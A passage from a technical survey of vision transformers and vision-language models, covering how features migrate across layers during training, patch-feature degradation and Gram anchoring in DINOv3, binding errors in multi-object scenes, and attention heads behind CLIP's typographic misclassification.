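Patch tokens that become outliers do lose information about their own patch, however. CLIP often misclassifies an object when someone writes the name of another object on it. When Jiang and colleagues moved outliers onto the patches with the writing, the success rate of this attack fell from 50.5 to 7.5 percent. Covering the writing with a plain colour reduced it to 7.6 percent. If the network had kept the word's content elsewhere, the attack should have worked more often after the outliers were moved.

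Such a loss does little harm in the sky, but a patch in the middle of a white shirt can look just as redundant. If its token becomes an outlier, any method that compares tokens will treat that patch as separate from the rest of the shirt. Misintegration also occurs when a method treats an outlier as a description of its patch, because it may then label a patch of sky as an aircraft.

How much this contributes to errors in grouping patches is unknown. If 2.37 percent of tokens are outliers, about 4.7 percent of random pairs contain at least one. Repeating Li's IsSameObject test without those pairs would show how many of the probe's mistakes come from outliers. Counting the outliers inside object outlines would show how often they fall on objects.

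## Following features through training

Researchers use "evolution" for two different changes in a ViT's features. In a trained network, features change from layer to layer as an image passes through. During training, the features at a single layer change from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to the next. Most of the evidence on ViT layers comes from trained networks. It shows that ViTs compute colours and textures in earlier layers than objects, but it doesn't show that they learned them in that order, or that a feature now at layer 4 was there from the start.

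### Matching a feature across checkpoints

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026), Järve, Khajuria and colleagues followed individual features across layers and training time. They trained a ViT-Tiny, a small model with 12 layers and 192 numbers per token, to classify ImageNet images. Its accuracy was 72.55 percent after 300 epochs, or passes through the training images. For each layer at each checkpoint they studied, they trained a separate sparse autoencoder with 960 entries on the [CLS] tokens of 100,000 images. They recorded how strongly each entry, or feature, responded to each of the 50,000 validation images, and called this list of responses the feature's activation profile.

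Each autoencoder has its own dictionary, so entry 17 at one checkpoint has nothing to do with entry 17 at the next. Järve's team therefore matched features by their profiles. Suppose a feature comes from layer 8 at epoch 1, and the question is whether layer 5 has it at epoch 40. They tested this in two ways:

- They ran the layer-8 autoencoder on the layer-5 activations and compared the feature's new profile with its original one. This test can miss a feature that now lies in a different direction.
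- They searched the layer-5 autoencoder for the entry whose profile was most like the original. This test works for any direction, but it misses the feature if the layer-5 autoencoder has not learned it.

The final score is the higher of the two results:

$$r=\max\Bigl(\rho(z,z'),\;\max_j\,\rho(z,z_j)\Bigr)$$

Here $z$ is the original profile, $z'$ is the profile from the first test, and $z_j$ is the profile of entry $j$ in the other autoencoder. Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, is 1 if the images have the same order in both profiles. In one example, a feature from layer 8 at epoch 1 responded to tube-shaped objects, and so did its best matches at later checkpoints.

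### Layer centre and drift

A feature often matches several layers at once, so Järve and colleagues summarise its location as a layer centre. They discard weak scores, keeping only those above half of the feature's best score (not counting its match with itself). If $S_\ell$ is a remaining score at layer $\ell$, with layers numbered from 0 to 11, the centre at one epoch is

$$m=\sum_\ell \ell\,P_\ell,\qquad P_\ell=\frac{e^{S_\ell}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

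The drift is the average centre over the last 5 percent of the epochs in which the feature is active, minus the average over the first 5 percent.

Suppose a feature at first matches layer 6 with a score of 0.4 and layer 7 with a score of 0.6. The weights are 0.45 and 0.55, so the centre is $0.45\times6+0.55\times7=6.55$. Near the end of training, the feature matches layer 4 with a score of 0.6 and layer 5 with a score of 0.4, so the centre is $0.55\times4+0.45\times5=4.45$. The drift is $4.45-6.55=-2.1$, so the feature has moved about two layers towards the input.

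A feature counts as migrating if it drifts by more than one layer, unless it matches so many layers that it has no clear location. A feature counts as stable if it drifts by less than half a layer and at least 70 percent of its weight stays within one layer of its main layer.

Drift can be negative because later layers lose a feature, without any earlier layer gaining it. If a feature matches layers 4 to 7 equally at first and only layer 4 later, its centre falls from 5.5 to 4. The feature then counts as migrating, although it matched layer 4 from the start.

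### Most migration is towards earlier layers

Few features moved to deeper layers: at most 4 percent of those from any one layer and epoch, mostly at early checkpoints. Moves to earlier layers were more common, particularly in the first part of training. Where migration was strongest, the average drift was about 2.5 layers toward the input. Järve and colleagues suggest that features tend to emerge in later layers and become detectable in earlier ones as the network reorganises.

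Features in the deep layers stabilized first. Those in the early layers also became more stable, but never to the same extent. Greater stability did not always mean that features lasted longer, though. Some features from early layers stayed detectable through much of training while moving to other layers, whereas features found in the middle and deep layers at early checkpoints tended to disappear soon.

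The team repeated the experiment on Mixed 10, a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes. The main patterns were similar, but the features that moved towards earlier layers came mostly from the later layers, whereas on ImageNet they came mostly from the early ones. Which layers reorganise most therefore seems to depend on the data.

They also sorted features from selected layers by the images that activate them. A class-specific feature responds at least twice as strongly to one ImageNet class as to any other. A superclass feature responds to a small group of related classes.

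| Reference epoch | Class-specific | Superclass | Other | Active features | Class-specific share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0 | 755 | 825 | 8% |
| 100 | 259 | 22 | 678 | 959 | 27% |
| 200 | 401 | 35 | 872 | 1,308 | 31% |
| 300 | 461 | 42 | 903 | 1,406 | 33% |

The number of class-specific features rose from 70 to 461, but most of the rise in their share came in the first 100 epochs. After that, the number grew mainly because more features of all kinds were active. A feature's type was not clearly related to how it migrated.

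The size of the dictionary affects these counts. With 960 entries, an autoencoder cannot give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own entry. On ImageNet, features in the later layers responded to a wider mix of classes than those in the early layers, the reverse of what one would expect from a classifier. On Mixed 10, which has only ten classes, the later layers were more selective. Järve's team think the small dictionary may explain this difference between the datasets.

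### How far the migration result can be trusted

The autoencoders could account for some of the apparent movement. As Paulo and Belrose found with a language model, autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features, so a feature may seem to vanish from a layer that still has it. The second test's matching score can also be too high, because it is the best of up to 960 correlations, one of which may be fairly high by chance. Järve and colleagues acknowledge that stronger claims would require several runs with different random seeds.

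The study covered one small architecture, trained only with supervision, and examined only its [CLS] token. [CLS] gets its information about the image from the patches, so a feature may appear in it at an earlier layer either because the patches now compute the feature earlier or because attention now moves it to [CLS] earlier. Only the first would change the order of processing in the patches. Applying the same method to patch tokens could distinguish the two, but the [CLS] experiment on ImageNet alone took about 192 hours on a large GPU.

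### Similarity of whole layers during training

A less computationally demanding way to follow training is to compute CKA between the same layer at two epochs. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) does this for every pair of epochs and uses the maps to divide the training of a ResNet-18 into three phases. According to Järve and colleagues, it found that deep layers may change more than early ones when training continues for long on data the network already fits. Järve and colleagues saw more change in the early layers, but they did not train in that way. CKA on their own model captured the general trend but did not distinguish features that moved, stayed or spread.

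Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-II*, trained a ViT-Small for 100 epochs on 100 ImageNet classes and compared its layers at each epoch using CKA and SVCCA. SVCCA, the older measure, takes the strongest directions in each layer and looks for correlations between them. By both measures, the layers became less alike early in training, and then the scores levelled off. At the end of training, layers 4 and 5 were the least similar pair of neighbouring layers, while neighbouring layers from 6 to 12 were highly similar.

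They also estimated how many dimensions the [CLS] vectors of different images occupy locally. The method compares each vector's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. The second nearest is typically 41 percent farther away in two dimensions, but only 7 percent farther in ten. The estimated number of dimensions rose early in training and then levelled off. In the finished model, it was highest at layer 8 and low at layer 12. This pattern across layers fits the earlier finding that autoencoders generally need larger dictionaries in deeper layers, except in the last two.

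The two 2026 studies agree that most of the reorganisation takes place early. But Kapil and Upla cannot confirm that features move towards earlier layers, because they compared different layers at one epoch and did not follow any feature between epochs. If a feature for fur moved from layer 9 to layer 6 while one for wheels moved the other way, the layers could remain as similar to each other as before.

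Kapil and Upla also report that patch tokens stay strongly coupled throughout training. They measure coupling as the share of the tokens' covariance matrix that lies off the diagonal. A high share is weak evidence of strong coupling, because each of the 197 tokens has 196 off-diagonal entries and only one on the diagonal. Even if the off-diagonal entries were a tenth as large as the diagonal ones, they would make up 95 percent of the total.

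### Better images, worse patches

Grouping patches into objects depends on the patch tokens, and the most detailed record of how these change during training comes from DINOv3. Siméoni's team trained this 6.7-billion-parameter model for a million iterations of 4,096 images each. They combined DINO's loss on [CLS] with a patch loss called iBOT. In iBOT, the student network processes an image with some patches hidden and learns to predict the outputs that the teacher network produces for those patches from the whole image.

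A linear classifier that predicted the image's class from [CLS] improved throughout training. Another that assigned each patch to a category, a form of segmentation, got worse after about 200,000 iterations and eventually fell below its early level. Patch classification also got worse in a model with 1.1 billion parameters after about the same number of iterations.

Maps of the similarity between one patch and all the others show what went wrong. At 200,000 iterations, the patches most similar to the chosen one formed a smooth, compact region. By 600,000, many unrelated patches elsewhere in the image also resembled it. Patches were becoming more similar to [CLS] over the same period, and this alone can make them resemble one another. Take two perpendicular patch vectors of length 1, whose similarity is 0, and add to both the same global vector $g$, of length 2 and perpendicular to each. Their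 cosine similarity becomes

$$\frac{(a+g)\cdot(b+g)}{\lVert a+g\rVert\,\lVert b+g\rVert}=\frac{4}{\sqrt5\,\sqrt5}=0.8$$

A linear classifier can ignore the direction of $g$ if it can still read $a$ and $b$, so the falling segmentation score suggests that the patches' own content had also become harder to read.

The decline also occurs in methods other than DINO. *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that longer training can harm segmentation in all sixteen self-supervised methods it tested. It introduced a score that estimates patch-feature quality without labels. Using this score to choose a checkpoint improved segmentation by an average of 3.0 points. Stopping early avoids the decline but gives up any later improvement in [CLS].

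In *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), which trains directly on patches, the patch tokens began to drift towards their image's average token after 250,000 iterations. Adding a loss term that keeps the tokens distinct raised the segmentation score on ADE20K by 2.7 points. *CODI* (2026) links the decline to a few "representative patches" that receive much of the [CLS] token's attention, and argues that segmentation needs every patch to be informative.

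### Gram anchoring

Siméoni's team countered the decline by making the model keep the similarities between patches that it had at an earlier checkpoint. The rows of the matrix $X_S$ are the student's patch tokens for one image, each scaled to length 1, and the rows of $X_G$ are the tokens from the earlier checkpoint, called the Gram teacher. Each product $XX^\top$, a Gram matrix, then contains the cosine similarity of every pair of patches. The loss is the squared difference between the two matrices:

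$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}}=\bigl\lVert X_SX_S^\top-X_GX_G^\top\bigr\rVert_F^2$$

Suppose a patch on a mug and a patch on a plate have a similarity of 0.2 in the Gram teacher but 0.7 in the student. The pair appears twice in the matrix, so it adds $2\times(0.7-0.2)^2=0.5$ to the loss. The student's tokens can still change without affecting the loss. For example, rotating them all by the same matrix $R$ leaves it unchanged, because $(X_SR)(X_SR)^\top=X_SX_S^\top$.

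This loss applies only after the first million iterations, and the current teacher replaces the Gram teacher every 10,000 iterations. The best version gives the Gram teacher images at twice the normal resolution, then averages its feature maps down to the student's size, which smooths them.

| Gram teacher | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation (ADE20K) | Depth error (NYU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 50.3 | 0.307 |
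| From 200,000 iterations, normal resolution | 88.0% | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| From 200,000 iterations, double resolution | 88.0% | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| From 100,000 iterations, double resolution | 87.9% | 55.7 | 0.284 |

Segmentation improved by more than five points with almost no loss in classification performance. A Gram teacher taken after a million iterations gave worse results because its own patch similarities had already deteriorated. Scores improved clearly within 10,000 iterations, so most of the damage was evidently reversible. The network may have kept much of the local information throughout, but 10,000 iterations cover about 41 million images, enough to relearn a good deal.

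*HERO* (2026), an encoder for microscope images of tissue, also uses this method, with its own checkpoint from step 200,000 as the Gram teacher for another 20,000 steps.

### An anchor can only preserve what it has

Gram anchoring copies the teacher's patch similarities, including any wrong ones. If the teacher, an earlier checkpoint, gives similar features to patches on two different dogs, the loss keeps those features similar. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* provides evidence that this matters. The study trained two models at each of four sizes for 300 epochs, one with the iBOT patch loss and one without. For ViT-Base, it also tested Gram teachers from two sources, each saved at epoch 250.

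The table shows the final ViT-Base models. In the matching test, the model must locate a small crop in the original image by comparing patches. In the tracking test, it follows objects through a video by passing their labels between similar patches.

| Training of ViT-Base | Patches matched | Tracking |
|---|---|---|
| DINO loss only | about 42% | 61.8 |
| With the patch loss | 24.8% | 55.5 |
| With the patch loss, anchored to its own earlier checkpoint | 30.1% | 57.6 |
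| With the patch loss, anchored to the DINO-only model | 40.8% | 61.4 |

The patch loss made patches much harder to match, even though it is meant to improve local features. Its targets are the teacher's outputs rather than pixels, so a model can get a low patch loss by giving every patch of a building similar features. Anchoring the model to an earlier version of itself recovered only part of the lost matching performance, while using a teacher trained without the patch loss recovered nearly all of it.

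The tracking errors include a clear case of misintegration. When two similar dogs overlapped in a video, the ViT-Base with the patch loss was more likely to swap their identities. It was also worse at finding an object again after something had hidden it. ViT-Large made these errors less often, and the patch loss slightly improved its tracking, from 62.9 to 63.1. Standard Gram anchoring then made its tracking worse, although segmentation improved.

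### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a new task, usually with much less data. Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned their supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP on two tasks, recognising 200 bird species and eight types of blood cell under a microscope. They then relabelled the neurons with the same images and words as before.

In both cases, late layers ended up with fewer different labels. After training on blood cells, more neurons had labels for colours and textures, and fewer had labels for objects, activities, and natural elements and organisms. After training on birds, colours became more common, and the share of natural elements rose slightly on average, with a large increase in the late layers of CLIP. DINOv2 and the supervised model hardly changed in this category and were more accurate on the birds, at 87 and 84 percent compared with CLIP's 80. Dorszewski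 and colleagues think these two models already distinguished animals well enough. The changes were concentrated in late layers, which agrees with Raghu's finding that fine-tuning barely alters the first four or five layers.

The labels can't show whether the network has forgotten the missing concepts, though Dorszewski and colleagues describe them as forgotten. If ten neurons that once had labels such as "violin" and "library" now detect ten different wing patterns, they may all get the label "bird", so the number of distinct labels falls while the number of bird features rises. The network may also still represent violins through combinations of neurons. A linear probe for violins before and after fine-tuning would show whether it has lost the information.

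Fine-tuning can also change which models resemble each other. In *Objectives Matter* (2023), fine-tuning made an MAE very similar, by CKA, to a DINO model that had not been fine-tuned.

Training on whole-image labels can harm the patch features too. *Diminishing Returns in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) took a model pretrained to fill in hidden pixels and trained it further on either classification or a spatial task. Before this further training, the similarity maps showed faint but coherent regions. Classification made the maps noisier and obscured the regions, although the average relation between similarity and distance hardly changed. The spatial task produced well-organised patch features and made linear probes on them more accurate.

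### Consequences for misintegration

Because features can move by two or three layers during training, the layer at which a network combines colour with shape, or one patch with another, may also change. A correction that removes a misleading feature at layer 6 of one checkpoint may miss that feature in the next checkpoint. This is less of a problem late in training, when features have mostly stopped moving, but further training on a new task can change the late layers again.

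During DINOv3's training, unrelated patches became more alike while ImageNet accuracy rose, so a developer who monitored only that accuracy would have missed the increase in wrong grouping. The loss on [CLS] contributes to wrong grouping because it preserves the content of each patch only indirectly.

Segmentation scores can also miss the problem, because a model scores well by labelling every dog patch "dog", whether or not it can tell two dogs apart. In ViT-Base, the patch loss raised segmentation on Pascal VOC from 65.6 to 67.9 but lowered tracking by 6.3 points. So a model can get better at recognising dog patches while getting worse at telling the dogs apart.

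## Errors of vision-language models in scenes with several objects

Vision-language models give written answers to questions about images. Most have three parts. A ViT, often taken from CLIP or SigLIP, turns the image into patch tokens. A projector converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image tokens and the question, and generates its answer one token at a time.

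Projectors differ in whether they can mix information from different patches. LLaVA uses a single linear layer and LLaVA-1.5 a two-layer network, and both process each token separately. BLIP-2 and Idefics2 use attention to condense the image into fewer tokens, so their projectors can blend the features of two objects. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, points out that none of these models has a component designed to attach attributes to objects.

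Suppose a model is shown a red square and a blue circle and describes the circle as red. The ViT may have mixed the two colours in its patch tokens, or a condensing projector may have averaged the two objects. The language model may also have received both objects intact and taken the colour from the wrong one. All three faults produce the same answer, so the answer alone does not show which one occurred.

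### Search, counting and description

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, all since superseded, on tasks from research on human vision. In an easy search task, the models had to say whether there was a green circle among 4 to 50 red ones. All four were always right. In a harder version, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so only the combination of colour and shape identified it. Accuracy was about 90 percent with five objects and dropped substantially as the number rose. The number of objects alone therefore can't explain the errors.

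In the counting task, accuracy was high for up to five objects and fell sharply for six or more. It was highest when every object had its own colour and shape, and lowest when all were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute both results to interference between objects with shared features. But swapping attributes between identical objects changes nothing, so errors in counting them are more likely to be failures to represent the objects separately than illusory conjunctions.

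The description task tests more directly whether models give attributes to the wrong object. The models had to list the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 8 to 15. Campbell's team counted the "feature triplets" in each scene, which are sets of three objects where one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features may report a yellow X. Errors increased with both the number of triplets and the number of objects.

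Another experiment tested the effect of splitting a scene into separate images. Each problem contained three pairs of objects, and the model had to choose which of two pairs showed the same relations as the third. The table gives accuracy in percent when all the objects were in one image and when each pair had its own image.

| Task | GPT-4v, one image | GPT-4v, split | GPT-4o, one image | GPT-4o, split | Gemini, one image | Gemini, split |
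|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the matching pair | 91 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 56 | 60 |
| Naming a pair's relation | 80 | 91 | 88 | 98 | 84 | 89 |
| Listing all features | 85 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Naming one feature | 95 | 98 | 86 | 94 | 81 | 83 |

Splitting the scene helped wherever there was room for improvement, which fits interference between objects. The improvement does not show where the interference occurs, because separate images both prevent mixing in the ViT and make the language model's task easier. Gemini's main difficulty was probably with the comparison instead, since it listed every feature correctly but chose the matching pair only slightly more often than chance.

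### Newer models, and answers that don't need the image

Chodavarapu tested more recent open models on multiple-choice questions about photographs, with three options each. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL3-8B correctly answered 40 to 51 percent of the questions about spatial relations and 39 to 45 percent of the counting questions, where guessing gives 33 percent. These models are small and predate the frontier models of 2026, which may do much better. A program generated the questions from existing image labels and nobody checked them by hand, so some of the errors may be due to faulty questions.

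He repeated the test with a plain grey image in place of each photograph. For spatial questions, the real image had added only 5 to 10 points. Six models scored 66 to 95 percent without the photographs on 500 questions about relations such as that between a man and his trousers. Under one wording of the prompt, Idefics2 scored higher with the grey image (95.2 percent) than with the photograph (89.8 percent). A language model can often guess that the man wears the trousers, so a correct answer does not prove that the model bound anything.

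A wrong answer does not prove that the image tokens lacked the information. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 questions raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on the spatial questions of an independent benchmark from 62.8 to 85.9 percent, while LLaVA-1.5 gained only 3.2 points. LLaVA-NeXT's large gain may come from better use of the image tokens or from a change in how the model chooses among the options.

### Position codes that tie attributes together

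*Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) examined how the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B connects a colour with a shape. The model received an image of several coloured shapes and a sentence that named all but one of them, such as "This image contains a red square and a", and had to name the remaining object. A later version of the paper (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to seven models.

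They found that the language model uses positions in the image as labels for objects. In Qwen2-VL, it does so in three stages. The table shows the layers where they found the responsible attention heads by patching, and the layers where the relevant information was clearest in the residual stream.

| Stage | What the heads do | Heads | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve a position | At the words "red square", find the matching patches and copy their position | 12–16 | 14–17 |
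| Select a position | At the last word, choose the position of the object not yet named | 18–19 | 18–21 |
| Retrieve features | Use this position to read the colour and shape from the patches | 20–27 | 23–26 |

To test the first stage, the researchers patch activations between runs on two images. The first image has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the second swaps them. The sentence names the red square in both cases. The researchers copy the heads' output at "red square" from the second image's run into the first's. If the heads carry a position, the language model should now locate the red square on the right, select the left as the place still to be described, and output "red" again. The heads with the greatest effect were mostly in layers 12 to 16. The named object's colour and shape can't explain the change, since they are the same in both runs.

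In another experiment, the 2025 study changed the keys of the image tokens. For two places $A$ and $B$, the researchers averaged the difference between the keys over many images, which leaves the positional part and removes most of what depends on particular objects. They then used this difference, $D$, to exchange the two places:

$$k'_A=k_A+D,\qquad k'_B=k_B-D$$

When asked for the colour of the shape at $A$, the model now gave the colour of the object at $B$. The swap worked in 93 to 99 percent of cases in layers 21 to 28, depending on the places, but far less well in earlier layers. This is strong evidence that the late heads look objects up by position. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, also argues that vision-language models represent object locations linearly.

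### Why shared attributes blur the position

The first stage depends on matching words to patches, and this is harder when objects share attributes. Suppose a head's attention score is 4 for a patch that is both red and square, 2 for a patch with only one of these properties, and 0 for any other. In a grid with nine different colours and nine different shapes, the red square receives

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4+8}\approx87\%$$

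of the attention. In a grid with every combination of three colours and three shapes, four other objects match halfway, and the share falls to

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4+4e^2+4}\approx62\%$$

The position that the head copies is a weighted average, so in the second grid it contains much more of the other objects' positions.

As this example predicts, Assouel's team found that position codes were weaker in images with shared attributes, both at the words for objects already named and at the last word. They tried to repair the code by replacing the last token's vector at layer 18 with an average from images that had more varied objects and the missing object in the same place.

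| Grid | Varied objects | Shared attributes | Shared attributes, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The repair closed about half of the gap. It did not change the image tokens, so in the cases it corrected, those tokens must have held the right colour and shape in a form that the later heads could use, and the language model had attended to the wrong place. However, the replacement vector gives the model the position of the missing object, which it would otherwise have to work out. The 2025 version left open why the codes get weaker, while the 2026 version attributes the errors to interference during the first stage.

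### Pointing at one object at a time

People avoid such interference by attending to objects one at a time. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) asked whether a vision-language model can do the same if it writes each object's coordinates before it answers.

The first experiment tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B's representations of different objects overlap. It measured the similarity between the model's tokens for single letters in 16 combinations of colour and shape. If the model reuses one code for "green" and one for "T", a green T should be moderately similar to a green L and to a red T. If it has a separate code for each combination, a green T should be no more similar to these than to a red L. The measured similarities had a correlation of 0.93 with the shared-code pattern and 0.63 with the separate-code pattern. The 0.63 is not evidence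 of separate codes, because the two ideal patterns themselves correlate at 0.63 when there are 16 combinations and objects that share one attribute have a similarity of one half.

As expected from overlapping codes, the model attended to the wrong objects when it searched for a target among many letters. Its attention went mainly to letters that shared the target's colour or shape, and much less to letters that shared neither.

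Haputhanthri's team then fine-tuned one copy of the model to answer directly and another, the pointing copy, to list each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering. In the search task, every training image contained 50 letters with at most one target. Both copies became nearly perfect on such images, but only the pointing copy still did well on images with more targets. More targets should make the task easier, so the direct copy had evidently learned some shortcut instead of how to search. After fine-tuning, the pointing copy also paid much less attention to the distractors.

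The counting results are similar but are weaker evidence about binding. Both copies were trained on images with up to 10 objects and then tested on counting 11 to 15. The direct copy's accuracy dropped to zero for larger numbers, while the pointing copy still counted well. The direct copy may have learned never to output a number above 10, because no answer in its training was higher, whereas the pointing copy can read the number off its own list. On real photographs, both copies counted poorly even within the training range.

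The coordinates reflect a real change in attention. In Molmo-7B, which was trained to point, the centre of attention in layer 19 closely followed the coordinates it was writing. Copying the attention pattern for one object into the step for another made the model more likely to write the coordinates of the object the pattern came from. If that object came later in the sequence, the model continued from there and skipped the objects in between.

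### Was the information in the visual tokens?

Pointing, where the model lists objects' coordinates before answering, suggests that the image tokens often already contain the information needed for a correct answer. In a language model where each token draws only on earlier ones, the representations of an image placed before the text are fixed by the time the model starts writing. Listing coordinates can't add anything to the image tokens, so it must help by changing how the model uses them.

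This argument applies to a single model as it writes, not to the comparison between the two fine-tuned copies. Haputhanthri's team fine-tuned all the weights, so training may also have improved the pointing copy's image tokens. That copy also learned from the colour and shape of every object, while the direct copy learned only from the final answers. The repair at layer 18 is better evidence because it changed neither the weights nor the image tokens. It also fits the probes of DINOv2, where Huang and colleagues found most of the colour-shape pairings in the patch tokens.

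These results don't rule out errors that originate in the ViT. The test images contain clearly separated shapes on a plain background, and each shape covers several patches. In a photograph of a crowd, where people are partly hidden and each person covers only a few patches, more of the errors may already be in the visual tokens. Freezing the ViT and training only the language model to point at people in such photographs would show how well it can locate them from the existing tokens.

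### Image tokens change little inside the language model

Two 2026 studies suggest that the language model changes the image tokens rather little as it processes them, which may limit how many of the ViT's mistakes it can correct by reorganising those tokens.

Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, followed image and text tokens through LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. By several measures, including the number of directions in which the tokens vary, the image tokens stabilized after a few layers, while the text tokens kept changing. When the researchers replaced the image tokens at a late layer with those from an earlier one, the captions kept almost the same meaning, however many layers lay between. Replacing text tokens in the same way changed the captions more as the gap between layers grew.

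Comparing captions by meaning is a coarse test of binding, since "a red car beside a blue van" and "a blue car beside a red van" would probably score as similar. A small change to the image tokens could therefore affect colours but hardly change the score.

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, found a similar contrast in PaliGemma-3B, whose language model has 18 layers. They copied tokens from layers 2 to 4 into layers 15 to 17 and used KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes, to measure how much the next-word prediction changed. The divergence was 0.20 for image tokens and 34.23 for text tokens.

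This comparison exaggerates the difference. The text tokens include the last one, from which the model predicts the next word, so overwriting it at a late layer destroys most of the computation. Image tokens may no longer matter at layer 15 because their information has already passed into the text tokens. Copying early image tokens into the middle layers had a larger effect, 0.89. Shanbhag's team also reports that the similarity between an image token's values at consecutive layers is still about 0.91 around layer 14, but six changes of that size, each in a new direction, would reduce the similarity to $0.91^6\approx0.57$.

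The language model still needs the image tokens, even though they change little. When Ghosh and colleagues removed them after an early layer, single-word answers held up fairly well, but captions became much worse. Captions approached their normal quality only if the image tokens stayed available until late in the network. In PaliGemma, attention to the image peaked at layer 16, near the end.

These results are consistent with the position codes in Qwen2-VL, where heads in layers 20 to 27 retrieve colours and shapes from the patches. The image tokens apparently store this information, and the text tokens combine what they retrieve with the question. If so, the ViT has to do most of the grouping of patches into objects, and a language model that receives two objects' colours mixed in one token will probably not separate them.

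This division of labour depends on the model's design. The ViT usually processes the image without the question, but *Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) describes a ViT that receives both. That ViT's middle layer already separates scenes that contain the object the question is about from scenes that don't, so part of the integration takes place in the visual network.

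### Written words that override the object

CLIP's ViT tends to identify an object as the word written on it. If "goose" is written on a photograph of a cat, the summary vector represents the word's meaning as if it were the object. Researchers have traced this error, which wrongly combines the text with the object, to particular attention heads.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) wrote the name of a wrong class on images from 100 ImageNet classes. They trained linear probes on the [CLS] token at every layer of five OpenCLIP models to predict either the object or the written word. Probe accuracy for the object rose gradually across the layers. Accuracy for the word was low in the first half of the network, then rose sharply to over 99 percent at the last layer. Attention steps raised accuracy for both, while feed-forward steps tended to lower it.

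To find the heads responsible, they placed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and calculated each head's typographic attention score:

$$T=\frac{\text{attention from [CLS] to patches with text}}{\text{attention from [CLS] to all patches}}$$

summed over the images. In ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all of them in the second half of the network. The highest score belonged to head 5 in layer 6, and the word became easy to read only after the layers with such heads.

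They tested whether these heads cause the error by setting the heads' contributions to [CLS] to zero, one additional head at a time, and stopping before accuracy on normal images fell by more than 1 percent. This required changing at most 10.1 percent of a model's heads. In ViT-B, accuracy on images with misleading words rose from 46.9 to 66.8 percent, while accuracy on normal images rose slightly, to 75.0 percent. The remaining gap of about eight points means that the words still had some influence or covered useful parts of the image.

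A second intervention left the heads in place but changed how strongly [CLS] attended to itself in them. Raising this self-attention reduced what [CLS] took from the patches, and the written word misled the model less often, while lowering it made the attack more effective. The word's meaning therefore reaches [CLS] through these heads. This fits the result from Jiang's team, who weakened the same attack by moving high-norm outliers onto the patches containing the writing.

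In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) object that a high attention score does not show what a head responds to, and that such scores become noisier in deeper models. They trained a sparse transcoder with a separate encoder for each head. Some heads had mostly features for kinds of object, while in others the images that activated a feature had only similar writing in common. Turning the attention of these latter heads away from the image patches improved accuracy under typographic attack by up to 46.9 percent across five CLIP models and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1 percent. Another version suppresses a head only when its output is unusually large, which reduces the loss of accuracy on images without text.

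Both methods mainly protect the summary vector. Hufe and colleagues warn that in their version the patch tokens still carry the writing, and models such as LLaVA pass these tokens to the language model. A vision-language model built on the corrected ViT could therefore read "goose" from the patches and answer wrongly.
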